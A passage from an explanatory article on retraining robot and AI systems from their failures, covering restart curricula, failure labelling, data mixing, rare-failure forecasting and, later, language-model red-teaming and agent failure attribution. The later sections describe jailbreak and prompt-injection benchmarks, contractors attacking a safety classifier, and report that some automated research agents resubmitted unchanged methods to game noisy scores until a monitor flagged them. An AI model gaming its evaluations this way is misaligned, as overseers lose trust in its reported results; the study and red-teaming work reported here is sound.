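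The loss was much greater when a failure had just appeared. The window then received 18.2% of restarts but supplied only 2.5% of the practice starts, because the store of recent states still held mostly older states. Replacing them took about 400 iterations, over a quarter of the roughly 1,500 the final version needed to reach its target. A team that judged the repair during those iterations could wrongly conclude that restarting before the failure does not work.

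### Counting the right failures

The training failures had misdirected the restarts because training and testing used different conditions. During training, the policy's actions included random noise, and the simulated robot's properties varied. Some movements might be impossible under those conditions and would keep getting restarts however much the policy practised. A movement that failed only in the final tests would get no more than its uniform share. Increasing the share of restarts based on training failures 1.7-fold did not reduce the late failures.

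Chen therefore added a separate probe that runs the policy under test conditions. It splits the recordings into six-second pieces and starts a simulated robot 4 to 9 seconds before each piece, so that any failure has time to develop. The probe counts each robot's first failure and spreads the count over the one-second bin where it occurred and the ten bins before it. These counts determine where 15% of all restarts go. The probe repeats every 125 iterations, and older counts lose 30% of their weight each time.

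In an earlier version of the training program, the probe cut late failures from 23 to 2, from 22 to 10 and from 10 to 2 in three training runs. Before the experiment, Chen had defined success as a fall of at least 40% on average and in at least two of the three runs. In the final version, failures fell from 18 to 9 over three runs, out of 7,680 test attempts, and the policy did not reach its target any sooner. Chen says these counts are too small to establish an effect. All the tests were in simulation, with one type of robot and one library of movements.

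*MimicX* (2026) also uses failures to direct a humanoid's practice, but it identifies which parts of the body went wrong as well as when, and uses repeated verification to decide which policy updates to keep.

### Building scenes like the one before a failure

When a real robot fails, there is no simulator state to return to, unlike in a simulated dance, which can restart from any second. *Fail2Progress* (Huang, Alvina and colleagues, 2025) therefore searches for simulated scenes that match what the robot observed just before it failed.

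The robot plans with a *skill effect model*, a network that predicts how a skill, such as pushing or picking up an object, will change the relations between objects. In one task, the robot put coffee capsules into cups and then moved the cups to another table. The model had not learned that the capsules would move with the cups, so the robot arranged them wrongly.

After each skill, the robot compares the relations it observes with those the model predicted, and counts any mismatch as a failure. After a failure, it repeats the skill in a simulated copy of the scene. If the simulated result matches the real one, the prediction was wrong, and simulated data can help correct it. If not, the simulator may be inaccurate, and the method does not use that failure for training.

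The search looks for data that would change the model's predictions as much as possible while staying close to the failure. Let Γ be the current model and Γ⁺ the model after training on the new data. The ideal objective is

maximise KL(Γ⁺ ‖ Γ), with scenes drawn from P(R, O | S).

The *KL divergence* measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ. S is a simulated scene, and R and O are the relations and the three-dimensional image that the robot recorded before the failure. The condition therefore favours scenes that would have looked the same to the robot.

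Solving this exactly would mean retraining the model for every possible dataset. Huang and colleagues instead look for actions whose results the current model is unsure about, measured by the entropy

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

where p is the predicted probability of a relation, such as "the capsule is inside the cup". The search maximises the product of these entropies over the relations after the action. H is 0.69 when p is 50% and 0.20 when p is 95%. This shortcut has a weakness, because H is also low when the model is confidently wrong. Keeping the scenes close to a known failure probably limits the damage, since the simulator will supply the correct result whatever the model predicted.

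The search needs many different scenes, and an ordinary optimiser could return nearly the same one 20 times. *Stein variational inference* avoids this by moving a group of candidate scenes together. With M candidates s₁ to s_M, candidate i moves in the direction

(1/M) Σ_j [ k(s_j, s_i) ∇ ln P(R | s_j) + ∇k(s_j, s_i) ],

where k is close to 1 for similar scenes and close to 0 for different ones, and both gradients are with respect to s_j. The first part pulls candidates towards scenes with the right relations. The second pushes similar candidates apart, so the group spreads over different arrangements that all match the failure. The method finds the scenes this way, then keeps them fixed and searches for informative actions in each.

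A simulator then builds the scenes from simple shapes, such as boxes and drawers, and carries out the actions. This produces 20 new examples for further training a model originally trained on 40,000. The table shows the results on the tabletop task for one of three models, averaged over scenes with three, five and seven objects.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original model | 11% |
| 20 more general examples | 13% |
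| 2,000 more general examples | 16% |
| Original model, making a new plan after a failure | 24% |
| Targeted examples, each found by a separate gradient search | 45% |
| Random scenes with fixed actions | 48% |
| Targeted examples found by random sampling | 53% |
| Targeted examples found by Stein variational inference | 86% |

The 70-point lead over 2,000 general examples is partly due to differences in training. The general examples made up under 5% of a combined dataset, whereas the targeted ones had their own training stage. The comparisons with the other targeted searches are better evidence for the Stein method. It also produced more varied actions, and its scenes matched the failure more often.

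The repair also worked beyond the original scene. On a second task, moving several objects in one container, a model trained further only on scenes with three objects succeeded in 87% of tests with three objects, 81% with five and 71% with seven. The method succeeded about 80% of the time on the tabletop task with a real robot, in ten trials for each number of objects, but did worse when the researchers added noise to the robot's three-dimensional images. Huang and colleagues note that the simple shapes poorly match soft or complicated objects.

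### How far back to start

A run that starts too close to the failure leaves the system unable to recover, while one that starts too early consists mostly of steps the system has already mastered. The useful range can be narrow. In the earlier example, a taxiing aircraft pointing 30 degrees outwards moved sideways at 2.5 metres per second and could not recover once it was more than 8.66 metres from the centreline. If it turns outwards at the centreline, it passes the point of no return after about 3.5 seconds and leaves the runway about half a second later.

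| Start before the failure | Distance from the centreline | What the run can teach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 seconds | 9.4 m | Nothing that would keep this aircraft on the runway |
| 1 second | 7.5 m | A hard turn, begun within about half a second |
| 3 seconds | 2.5 m | An ordinary correction |
| 5 seconds | 0 m | Not turning outwards in the first place |
| 60 seconds | 0 m | The same, after 56 seconds of normal taxiing |

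Starting 60 seconds before the failure would put 93% of the samples in the first 56 seconds, when the policy already taxis well. Those samples have some use, since a mistake in that period could have contributed to the turn, but this is an inefficient way to practise the last four seconds.

When nobody knows where the mistake began, a team can use the success-rate limits from reverse curricula to choose where to start. They can run the current policy 20 times from each of several points before the failure. If it succeeds every time, the start is probably too early. If it succeeds sometimes, the policy has both good and bad outcomes to learn from. If it never succeeds, the state may be unrecoverable, or an expert may need to demonstrate a correction that the policy is unlikely to find by itself.

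These runs need some variation, such as small changes to the starting position or random noise in the actions. An exact repeat of the failed run would fail from every point on its path, even where a slightly different action would have prevented the failure. The team also has to repeat the measurement as the policy improves, because earlier results go out of date.

Fixed rules take less work but depend on an assumption about how quickly failures develop. In the worked example of BeyondMimic's rule, the average restart falls in a bin about 1.6 seconds before the bin containing the failure. BlinkMimic spreads its weight over ten seconds because its late failures develop from gradual drift. Fail2Progress goes back to the start of the failed skill, however long that skill takes. None of the three studies reports an experiment that varied only how far back to restart, so their choices are starting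 points for a new system and have not been shown to be optimal.

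## Labelling, mixing, retraining and checking the repair

Restarting a policy from states before its failures can be enough for reinforcement learning, but supervised training also needs the correct answer for every state the team collected. The team must then decide how much weight to give the new examples, retrain the policy, and check whether the system has improved without losing anything it could do before.

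### Where the correct answers come from

TaxiNet's network needs only position labels, which a simulator stores exactly, but a robot arm that learns movements directly needs an example of the right movement, which the simulator does not supply.

People can demonstrate movements, but their recordings contain errors too. To catch some of these errors, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HoloBrain-0 Technical Report*, project the robot's recorded joint positions onto the camera pictures and discard any recording in which the projection misses the arm. They found such errors in two large public collections of robot demonstrations. Bad labels do more harm in a failure dataset because it is small and teams often repeat its examples to give them more weight.

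A program can also compute labels from information that the policy will never have. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Runtime Feedback Through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models*, did this for a simulated robot arm that had to pick up fruit or vegetables without disturbing protected objects such as bottles. The program reads each protected object's position from the simulator, surrounds the object with an ellipsoid and computes

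h(x) = (x − c)ᵀ P⁻¹ (x − c) − 1,

where x is the gripper's position, c the ellipsoid's centre and P its shape. On the ellipsoid's surface h is 0, and it grows with distance. The label is the movement closest to the policy's own that satisfies

(rate of change of h) + 3h ≥ 0.

At h = 0.5, h may fall at a rate of up to 1.5, but at h = 0.1 the limit is 0.3, so the gripper has to slow down as it approaches a bottle. The policy kept control throughout, and the program only recorded the changes it would have made.

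The policy receives camera images and its own joint positions, so it cannot reproduce every such label. If a bowl hides a bottle from the camera, the program still steers around the bottle, and the policy gets an example of a detour with no visible reason.

The program is also a very limited expert, because it can avoid a bottle but cannot pick up an onion. When Cui and colleagues ran it as an active safeguard on three harder tasks, success fell from 81% to 0% with an onion, from 89% to 51% with a mango and from 8% to 0% with an apple. Yet its suggestions still improved the policy as training labels. To find out how much the labels themselves contributed, the team retrained the policy with the corrections removed, and again with corrections of the same size in random directions. These are the success rates on the harder apple task, averaged over three training runs:

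| Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 8.0% |
| Successful runs only | 8.4% |
| All records, corrections removed | 19.3% |
| All records, corrections in random directions | 20.0% |
| All records, real corrections | 34.2% |

The direction of the corrections therefore accounts for a little over half of the gain. Only 709 of the 6,535 records contained a changed movement, and in the others the label was the policy's own action. The result also depends on the task. On an easier task with a lemon, random directions led to 94% success and real corrections to 83%, though that comparison used only one training run.

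### Corrections generated by a model

People are expensive, and a program like this one needs exact positions that a real kitchen does not provide. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Failure*, generate the corrections with models that first learned from about a million samples of human video and then from robot recordings. One model proposes movements, another predicts what each movement will do to the scene, and a value model estimates how close the result is to success. For each state in a failed run, the method works as follows:

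1. It searches the successful runs for a state with similar estimated progress and a similar picture. If nothing is close enough, it generates no correction.
2. It generates several candidate movements by blending what the policy would do in the failed state with what it would do in the successful one. The weight on the successful state varies at random between 0.1 and 1.
3. It predicts the result of each candidate and keeps the one with the highest value as the training label.

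People reset the scenes and recorded whether each run succeeded, but did not correct the robot. The policy started from 25 demonstrations per task, and the robot then made 20 attempts per task in each of two rounds. Average success on five household tasks rose from 41.3% to 76.0% after the first round and 85.3% after the second.

The team also tested the corrections directly by putting the robot back into 30 failed states, executing one candidate correction and letting the original policy continue. The robot completed the task 19 times after the highest-ranked candidate, 10 times after the middle one and once after the lowest. The team gives no figure for how often the original policy succeeded without a correction, but reports that it typically failed again.

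Generating candidates and choosing badly among them was worse than generating none. All the policies below learned from the same robot runs, and each success rate comes from 75 tests.

| Label for the failed states | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No correction | 62.7% |
| Action copied from the similar successful state | 58.7% |
| Random candidate | 52.0% |
| Lowest-ranked candidate | 48.0% |
| Highest-ranked candidate | 85.3% |

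Two people then sorted 37 failed runs by how far the robot had strayed when the error began. In local failures, the gripper was within about 3 centimetres of a successful path. In medium failures, it was further away, but the robot could still finish the task. In unrecoverable failures, the scene had changed so much that the robot could not finish.

| Failure | Runs | Runs that supplied corrections | Share of frames used for training |
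|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 14 | 14 | 55% |
| Medium | 15 | 10 | 24% |
| Unrecoverable | 8 | 3 | 18% |

The method therefore mostly repairs failures that were already close to success. Chen and colleagues explain that larger deviations often have no similar successful state to start from, so a policy that rarely succeeds would give the method few starting points.

The 18% is more worrying, because those frames passed every automatic check although no action could have completed the task. The checks compare pictures and estimated progress, which don't always show that a change is irreversible. These frames made up only 6.95% of the training corrections, and the study did not measure whether they did harm. A team could estimate its own share of such frames by executing a random sample of corrections on the robot, as the researchers did in the 30 failed states.

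### How much failure data to mix in

Once the examples have labels, the team has to set their weight against the old data. Cui and colleagues minimise a weighted average of the errors ℓ,

L = Σ wᵢ ℓᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of example i. Giving a failure example a weight of 10 has the same effect on this average as *upsampling*, which here means putting ten copies of the example into the training set.

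Suppose a team has 10,000 ordinary pictures and 100 failure pictures. Some change to the network would lower the average squared error on the failure pictures by 4, but raise it on the ordinary ones. Training favours the change only if it lowers the average over all the pictures. The last column shows how much the average error on the ordinary pictures can rise before training stops favouring the change.

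| Copies of each failure picture | Failure share of the data | Failure pictures in a batch of 32 | Largest acceptable rise in ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 9% | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| 25 | 20% | 6.4 | 1 |
| 100 | 50% | 16 | 4 |

With one copy of each failure picture, training makes almost no change that worsens performance elsewhere, so the failure pictures have hardly any effect. With 100 copies, training corrects the failures even if ordinary performance becomes far worse, and the network forgets what it had learned. These are worst cases, because a large network can often correct the failures without a trade-off. Both problems did occur with TaxiNet, however. Retraining it required repeating the failure pictures, and the new controller was still less safe than the old one in one region.

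Copying failure pictures doesn't add variety. With 25 copies of each, there are still only 100 different failure pictures, and five wrong labels among them become 125 wrong examples.

Training on examples of success can help preserve behaviour that already works. Cui and colleagues tested this on a task with an onion by adding successful actions that needed no correction, each with a weight of 0.2. Success stayed at 89%, while the benchmark's penalty for unwanted contact fell from 20.9 to 16.5. For their main results, however, they gave these examples no weight. A second robot model passed the team's acceptance check at a weight of 0.5 but failed it at 0.3 and below, so a weight that suits one model may not suit another.

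Replaying data from earlier rounds is the usual defence against forgetting, but this study offers only weak evidence that it helps. Cui and colleagues compared a policy trained only on second-round records with one trained on an equal number of records drawn from both rounds. On the harder apple task, the second-round policy succeeded in 38.7% of runs and the mixed policy in 41.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A policy trained on all 6,535 records from both rounds succeeded in 36.0%. The only clear benefit was on another task, where the equal-sized mixture led to less unwanted contact than first-round records alone.

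This experiment was a weak test of forgetting because in every round the team started again from the original model and trained only a small set of added weights, so the policy never had to retain what it had learned in earlier rounds. A team that keeps training the same network probably needs old data more. Performance did not improve steadily as the team added data. Over five rounds on the onion task, the collection grew from 3,700 to 22,700 records, but success peaked in the second round and contact was lowest in the third.

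### When a safeguard is on during collection

Robots often run with a safeguard that overrides dangerous actions. The safeguard changes where the robot goes, so leaving it on while collecting failures, though seemingly prudent, changes which failures the team records.

Cui and colleagues ran the same policy from 46 starting states, once with the safeguard on and once with it off but still recording its suggestions. Thirty-two starts succeeded both ways and one failed both ways. Five succeeded only with the safeguard on, and eight only with it off. The runs with the safeguard on produced 2,700 failure records, of which 2,400 (88.9%) came from those eight starts. A team training on these records would mostly be correcting failures that occurred only with the safeguard on.

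This happened in one run on an onion task. The onion stood near the bottles, so the safeguard kept pulling the gripper away from both until time ran out. The retrained policy finished the same task with the safeguard off.

The percentage comes from very few runs. Each run stops after 300 steps, so 2,700 records are consistent with nine failed runs of full length, eight of them from these starts. The policy also generates its actions from random noise, so some starts might have led to a different outcome on a second run without any safeguard. Overall success hardly differed, at 40 of 46 runs with the safeguard off and 37 with it on.

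Other figures support the same conclusion, though. With the safeguard on, the number of records from well before contact, when a correction is most useful, fell from 430 to 163. Training a policy on the first round of records collected with the safeguard off raised success on the harder apple task from 8% to 34%, while the policy trained on records collected with the safeguard on failed the acceptance check.

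Which failures a team should collect depends on whether the safeguard will stay on in service. If it will, the team should include failures the safeguard causes, since these can also happen in service. If the aim is a policy that works without the safeguard, the safeguard should record without intervening. This is easy in a simulator but may be too dangerous on a real machine. In that case, the team can at least mark every step at which the safeguard acted, then repeat the failed runs in simulation from the same starting states with the safeguard off.

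### Looking for what retraining broke

The old safety analysis no longer applies once the policy is retrained. A team that found the failures by computing a backward reachable tube has to recompute the tube, and one that found them by search has to search again, over the whole space rather than only around the old failures.

A check that takes less effort can come before rollouts. Cui and colleagues accept a retrained policy only if its error on held-out records rises by no more than 10% and its actions stay close to the original's. They then switched this rule off to see what it would have rejected. A policy trained for 4,800 steps instead of the usual 800 exceeded the limit, with its error rising 11%, but it succeeded in 55% of runs on the harder apple task, compared with 36% for the accepted policy. The rule may catch a badly damaged policy, but it can't replace rollouts.

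Rollouts are most informative if the old and new policies start from the same states, because the team can then count repairs and new failures separately. When Cui and colleagues tested their retrained policy on tasks with moving obstacles, success on one task rose from 56% to 72%, but with only 18 starts, this was an increase from 10 successes to 13. Across two such tasks, the new policy fixed six starts, broke three and left 27 unchanged. If fixing and breaking were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about half the time.

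The tests should also include places and tasks that played no part in choosing the data. Cui and colleagues collected data only on the easier mango task and tested on nine others. Average success rose from 82.5% to 88.7% on the four other easy tasks and from 50.5% to 59.4% on the five harder ones. Success rose most on the apple task and stayed at zero on the harder lemon task. On the second robot model, success on the harder onion task fell from 31% to 25%.

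A test set stops being independent once a team uses it to make decisions. In the experiment with longer training, 2,400 steps gave a 54% success rate, much higher than the standard 800 steps did. Cui and colleagues still used 800 steps for their reported results, because they had found the better setting by looking at the test tasks and would need new tasks to confirm it.

### How many clean runs are enough

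Suppose the repaired system completes n runs without a failure. If its true failure probability is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. The 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 14% after 20 clean runs, 1% after 300 and 0.1% after 3,000. Doing 3,000 runs takes five hours in TaxiNet's simulator, at six seconds each, and 100 hours on a real robot that needs two minutes per attempt.

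The bound holds only if the runs are independent and their starting states are as varied as those the system meets in service. Twenty runs from nearly the same position provide little more evidence than one run. The count also restarts at zero whenever the policy changes. If a team retrains until the same 20 starts all succeed, it has fitted the policy to those starts, and the bound no longer applies.

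### Failures too rare for any test

A system that will make millions of runs can have failures that no affordable test will contain. Counting can't reveal them, but near misses might. Jones and colleagues, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), give every test input a score for how close it came to failure and extrapolate from the highest scores. If S(τ) is the share of inputs that score above τ, the method assumes that for high scores

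log S(τ) ≈ aτ + b,

fits this line to the highest scores and extends it to rarer events.

Suppose the score is an aircraft's greatest distance from the runway centreline. In 1,000 test runs, 1 in 10 goes beyond 4 metres, 1 in 100 beyond 5.5 metres and 1 in 1,000 beyond 7 metres. Runs become ten times rarer with each extra 1.5 metres, so the line predicts that 1 run in 100,000 will reach the runway's edge at 10 metres. None of the 1,000 runs reached the edge, so counting failures alone could only show that the rate is probably below 1 in 333.

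This precision depends on the line continuing. Suppose 1 run in 5,000 passes a misleading side marking that always causes the aircraft to leave the runway. The true failure rate is then at least 20 times the forecast, and the 1,000 tests had an 82% chance of never including the marking.

The forecasting method's own tests covered deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the evaluation set, with inputs of the same kind. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that the method's forecasts can be badly wrong when the evaluation lacks rare kinds of input. On toxic messages from real users, the method underestimated the highest risk for all eleven language models they tested. They point out that a better forecasting formula can't solve this if a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones.

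They solve this by changing the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small group representing the evaluation and a large group representing deployment. They forecast the large group's highest scores from the small group and train the model to reduce the forecast's error. A model could make the forecast accurate by becoming riskier everywhere, so they apply each score's correction only when it would lower that score.

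They tested this on a simulated agent that crosses a grid with rare traps. The squared error of the forecast fell by a factor of 14, so the typical error fell by a factor of nearly four, and the agent also performed better. Ordinary training for better performance reduced the error about as much. But when they also added a simple correction to the forecast itself, the new method reduced the error 52-fold and ordinary training reduced it 26-fold.

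Schwarzer and Niekum believe this is the first use of such forecasts outside language models, and a grid with traps is very different from a camera-guided aircraft. The training also needs inputs that contain information about the rare cases, so a team that has never seen a misleading side marking has no such inputs to put in the larger group.

### Four rounds of shirt folding

Lin and colleagues applied the whole process to HoloBrain-0, a robot control model from Horizon Robotics, using a physical two-armed robot that had to fold a T-shirt and put it on a pile. After each test, they grouped the failures by cause, recreated the failed situations with variations in lighting and position, and had people record how to recover. Most of these recordings lasted two to three seconds. With 20 tests per round, the success rate rose from 0% to 35%, then 50% and finally 75%.

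The team also recorded how far each failed run got. Converted to numbers of runs, the results are:

| Where the run ended | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first fold | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| First fold | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second fold | 7 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Third fold | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Fourth fold | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Stacking | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Completed | 0 | 7 | 10 | 15 |

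Failures at the second fold largely disappeared after the first round of corrections. Those at the fourth fold persisted until the last round and then fell from six to one.

Between rounds 3 and 4, success rose by 25 percentage points, but the average progress score rose only from 80.5% to 81.4%. The team explains that runs that fail late lose few points, so fixing them adds little. But the table also shows that three runs in round 4 ended before the first fold, compared with none in round 3. If those three had succeeded, average progress would have been about 96%. These early failures may be a side effect of the last retraining or due to chance, since three such runs also occurred in round 2.

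A rise from 0 to 15 successes in 20 is far too large to be chance. The last gain, from 10 in round 3 to 15 in round 4, is less certain, because a gap that large would appear in about one comparison in five even if the two policies were equally good.

The design can show that the later policies fold shirts better, but not that choosing data based on failures caused the improvement. Each round also increased the amount of data, and no comparison policy was trained on the same number of hours of ordinary demonstrations. Gupta and colleagues' navigation test, by contrast, compared equal amounts of targeted and untargeted data.

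Lin and colleagues evaluate with a fixed set of starting object positions, which makes the rounds easier to compare. But if the failures that guided data collection came from the same positions, the 75% partly measures performance on situations the team had already trained for. Testing on twenty new positions, chosen after the last round of training, would show how much of that performance carries over.

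## Language models and software agents

A language model writes text piece by piece, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. So it runs in a closed loop, like a taxiing aircraft, and its state is the conversation so far. A software agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run programs, search files or send messages. Its state also includes every result the tools have returned and every file it has changed.

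An early mistake stays in an agent's history and influences later steps. A team can often copy the whole state and restart from it, which is much harder with a robot arm. But nobody can write a signed distance that measures how close an agent is to making a false claim or leaking a password, so teams mostly find failures by searching for them.

### Training on failures that testers find

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test of this approach on a story-writing program. One model added a sentence to a three-sentence excerpt, and a second model, the classifier, had to block any sentence in which a character was injured. The team hired contractors to write injury sentences that the classifier would wrongly rate as safe, then trained the classifier on those sentences, a method called *adversarial training*.

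The adversarial examples came from three rounds. Contractors wrote examples by hand in the first, and GPT-3 paraphrased them in the second. In the third, the contractors used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. The 18,910 adversarial examples replaced the same number of ordinary ones, so every classifier trained on 166,210 examples.

Adversarial training roughly doubled the average time contractors needed to find a new failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The benefit extended somewhat beyond the attacks used in training, since classifiers whose adversarial training included only handwritten examples and paraphrases also took longer to break with the tool.

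But many failures remained. The final classifier resisted attacks written against its predecessors, while new attacks written against it worked nearly as well on the older classifiers. Ziegler and colleagues infer that these weaknesses had mostly been there from the start. Training had fixed the failures that the contractors found and left others, as expected from the locality argument. The contractors also tended to submit borderline cases. When the researchers used the same tool with different tactics, they found injuries that were more obvious but that the final classifier missed.

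On ordinary stories, the original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries. There was no sign that training did harm, but the test had little ability to detect an improvement. Even if training had halved the true failure rate, the test would have produced two or more misses about a quarter of the time.

More recent results are more favourable. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker model that trains against the models it attacks. To test whether the defence generalises, the researchers held out entire scenarios and whole classes of previously successful attacks. They report that GPT-5.6 resisted much harder attacks and scenarios than those it had trained on. Holding out whole classes is a stronger test than holding out individual prompts, because a new prompt may be a paraphrase of one in the training set.

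### One benchmark or several

How well a repair generalizes may depend on the variety of failures a team measures. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, studied this using AI agents, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, to devise the repairs. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a small language model for about 30 minutes, received its scores and tried again. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours.

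The study covered ten kinds of failure, each defined as a specific behaviour. *Sycophancy*, for example, meant giving in to a user's mistaken belief, and *prompt injection* meant obeying an instruction hidden in a document or tool result. Three to five benchmarks measured each failure in different ways. For *jailbreaks*, which trick a model into answering a harmful request, one benchmark added a string of text to the request, another reworded it and a third used a role-playing persona.

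For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A rise from 0.6 to 0.9 gives a fraction of 0.75. The agents maximised the geometric mean of these fractions, which penalises a repair that works on only some of the benchmarks. With fractions of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.55 but the geometric mean is 0.32. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

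The agents knew the names of the benchmarks but never saw the test examples, so they could not train on the failing prompts. The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flawed measure of success. These figures are somewhat inflated because each is the best of many noisy results, typically around 150.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner then tested whether the repairs generalised:

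- On a benchmark hidden from the agents, the top-ranked method improved on the original model for all ten failures.
- The gains also appeared when they applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.
- In multi-turn conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing tool, the repaired models did better for almost every failure and conversation length.

Petri provides the cleanest evidence for the repairs of these small models because the researchers used it only after they had selected their methods. They had used the hidden benchmark to select methods for the other two tests, and they also measured the larger models on that benchmark.

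When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the result did not generalise. A team that collects one kind of failing prompt and retrains until those prompts succeed may therefore fix the model only for those prompts. Larger training sets did not improve the scores.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. About 2,400 examples closed 65% of the safety gap measured by Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. But here Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score itself, so Petri was not an independent test of the result.

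Some agents also tried to raise their scores dishonestly. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the 39 was among the study's reported best methods. The researchers did not test whether the repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also note that the approach needs a benchmark, so it cannot start from a failure that nobody can yet measure.

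*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presents another automated agent that repairs safety failures through further training. The paper reports that the agent reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak more than methods that do not adapt to earlier results.

### When the visible error is not the first

The failures described so far are visible in a model's reply, but a tool-using agent can make a mistake many steps before anything looks wrong. Suppose a user asks an agent to total the quarter's sales, email the result to a client and enter it in the accounts. The true total is €482,000.

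| Step | What the agent does | Could a better action here still prevent the failure? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the correct sales file | Nothing has gone wrong yet |
| 2 | Reads the first 20 lines of the notes and misses line 35, which gives the amounts in cents | Yes, by reading all the notes |
| 3 | Writes a script that treats the cents as euros | Yes, by checking the units first |
| 4 | Runs the script and gets €48.2 million | Yes, by questioning the total |
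| 5 | Emails the total to the client | Yes, by checking before sending |
| 6 | Enters the total in the accounts system, which rejects it | No, the client already has the wrong figure |

The error message appears at step 6, but the useful training examples start between steps 2 and 5. An example that starts at step 6 might show the agent how to apologise to the client, but not how to avoid sending the wrong figure. It might even teach the agent to split the total into smaller entries that the system accepts.

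Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models can find the step responsible for a failure in a record like this. They define a *decisive error* as a step whose correction would turn the failure into a success, assuming the later steps are adjusted to match. If several steps qualify, they choose the earliest, which is step 2 in the example. Someone could argue that reading 20 lines was reasonable and that the mistake came at step 3.

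Disagreements over failure labels are common in practice. The Who&When dataset contains 184 failure records from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling them, or about 27 minutes per record, and each was unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels before discussing them with the others.

The researchers had GPT-4o read the records all at once, read them one step at a time, or repeatedly choose which half contained the error. GPT-4o was best at naming the responsible agent when it read the whole record at once, with 53.5% accuracy. It was best at finding the exact step when it read step by step, but it was right only 14.2% of the time. Both figures give equal weight to short records from automatically generated systems and longer ones from a hand-built system. Choosing a step at random would be right 11.6% of the time with the same weighting.

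Accuracy fell as records got longer and was close to zero for those with 93 to 130 steps. Finding an approximate location was easier. When GPT-4o read the whole record at once, it got within five steps of the error in 43% of records from the hand-built system. All three ways of reading also correctly identified which agent in that system made the most decisive errors. This may be enough to decide which agent needs new training data, even if most individual diagnoses are wrong.

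### Better ways to find the step

Later methods are considerably more accurate. In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a network called DuoTrace on successful runs to learn what normal steps look like. DuoTrace then scores each step of a failed run by how unusual it is. A language model diagnoses the failure using only the highest-scoring 20% of steps and the steps directly before and after them in the chain of tool calls.

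The table shows results on Who&When. The last column covers only the 58 records from the hand-built system, which are generally longer.

| Method | Correct agent | Correct step | Correct step, hand-built system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44.6% | 16.3% | 12.1% |
| FAMAS | 57.6% | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| AgenTracer | 63.6% | 32.1% | 20.7% |
| CORRECT | 62.5% | 41.9% | 20.7% |
| CORRECT with DuoTrace | 72.3% | 50.0% | 31.0% |

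The 50.0% is not directly comparable with the earlier 14.2%, because the new figures weight every record equally and most records are short. With the earlier weighting, it would be about 45%, still roughly three times the earlier figure.

CORRECT is a prompting method for diagnosing failures. AgenTracer is a model trained for the same task on about 2,500 failed runs with labelled steps, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026). AgenTracer's developers created failures by inserting faults into runs, which made labelling much easier because they knew where each fault was.

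FAMAS did best on the hand-built system, although it replays the task and ranks suspicious actions statistically instead of relying on a language model's verdict. Its lead over DuoTrace is only about six of the 58 records, but it suggests that rerunning a task can reveal causes that are hard to find by reading a long record. DuoTrace also shares a weakness with measures of image unfamiliarity, because a step can be unusual without being responsible for the failure. A responsible step, such as reading only 20 lines of a file, might also look normal.

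Accuracy is lower on a different test set, AgentErrata. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports that the AgentScope method found the exact step in 28 to 31% of failures in that dataset, compared with 2 to 4% for a language model that read the whole record. A team that trained on the steps AgentScope identified would therefore start from the wrong step in about seven out of ten failures.

### Comparing continuations from the first error

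Once a team knows where the first error is, it can keep the text up to that point and compare what might come next. This is called *step-level preference training*. Let h be the history before the error, "good" a continuation that leads to success and "bad" the one that led to failure. A common training loss is

L = −ln σ( β [ ln(π(good | h) / π₀(good | h)) − ln(π(bad | h) / π₀(bad | h)) ] ).

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability before training, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the good continuation becomes more likely and the bad one less likely.

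Both continuations share the same history, so the loss does not penalise the correct steps before the error. If the team instead compared complete failed and successful runs, training could also make the correct first step of the failed run less likely. In the sales example, the history would end after step 1. The agent would read all the notes in the good continuation and stop at line 20 in the bad one.

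The method depends on finding the right step. If the failure were traced to step 6, both continuations would begin after the client had received the wrong figure.

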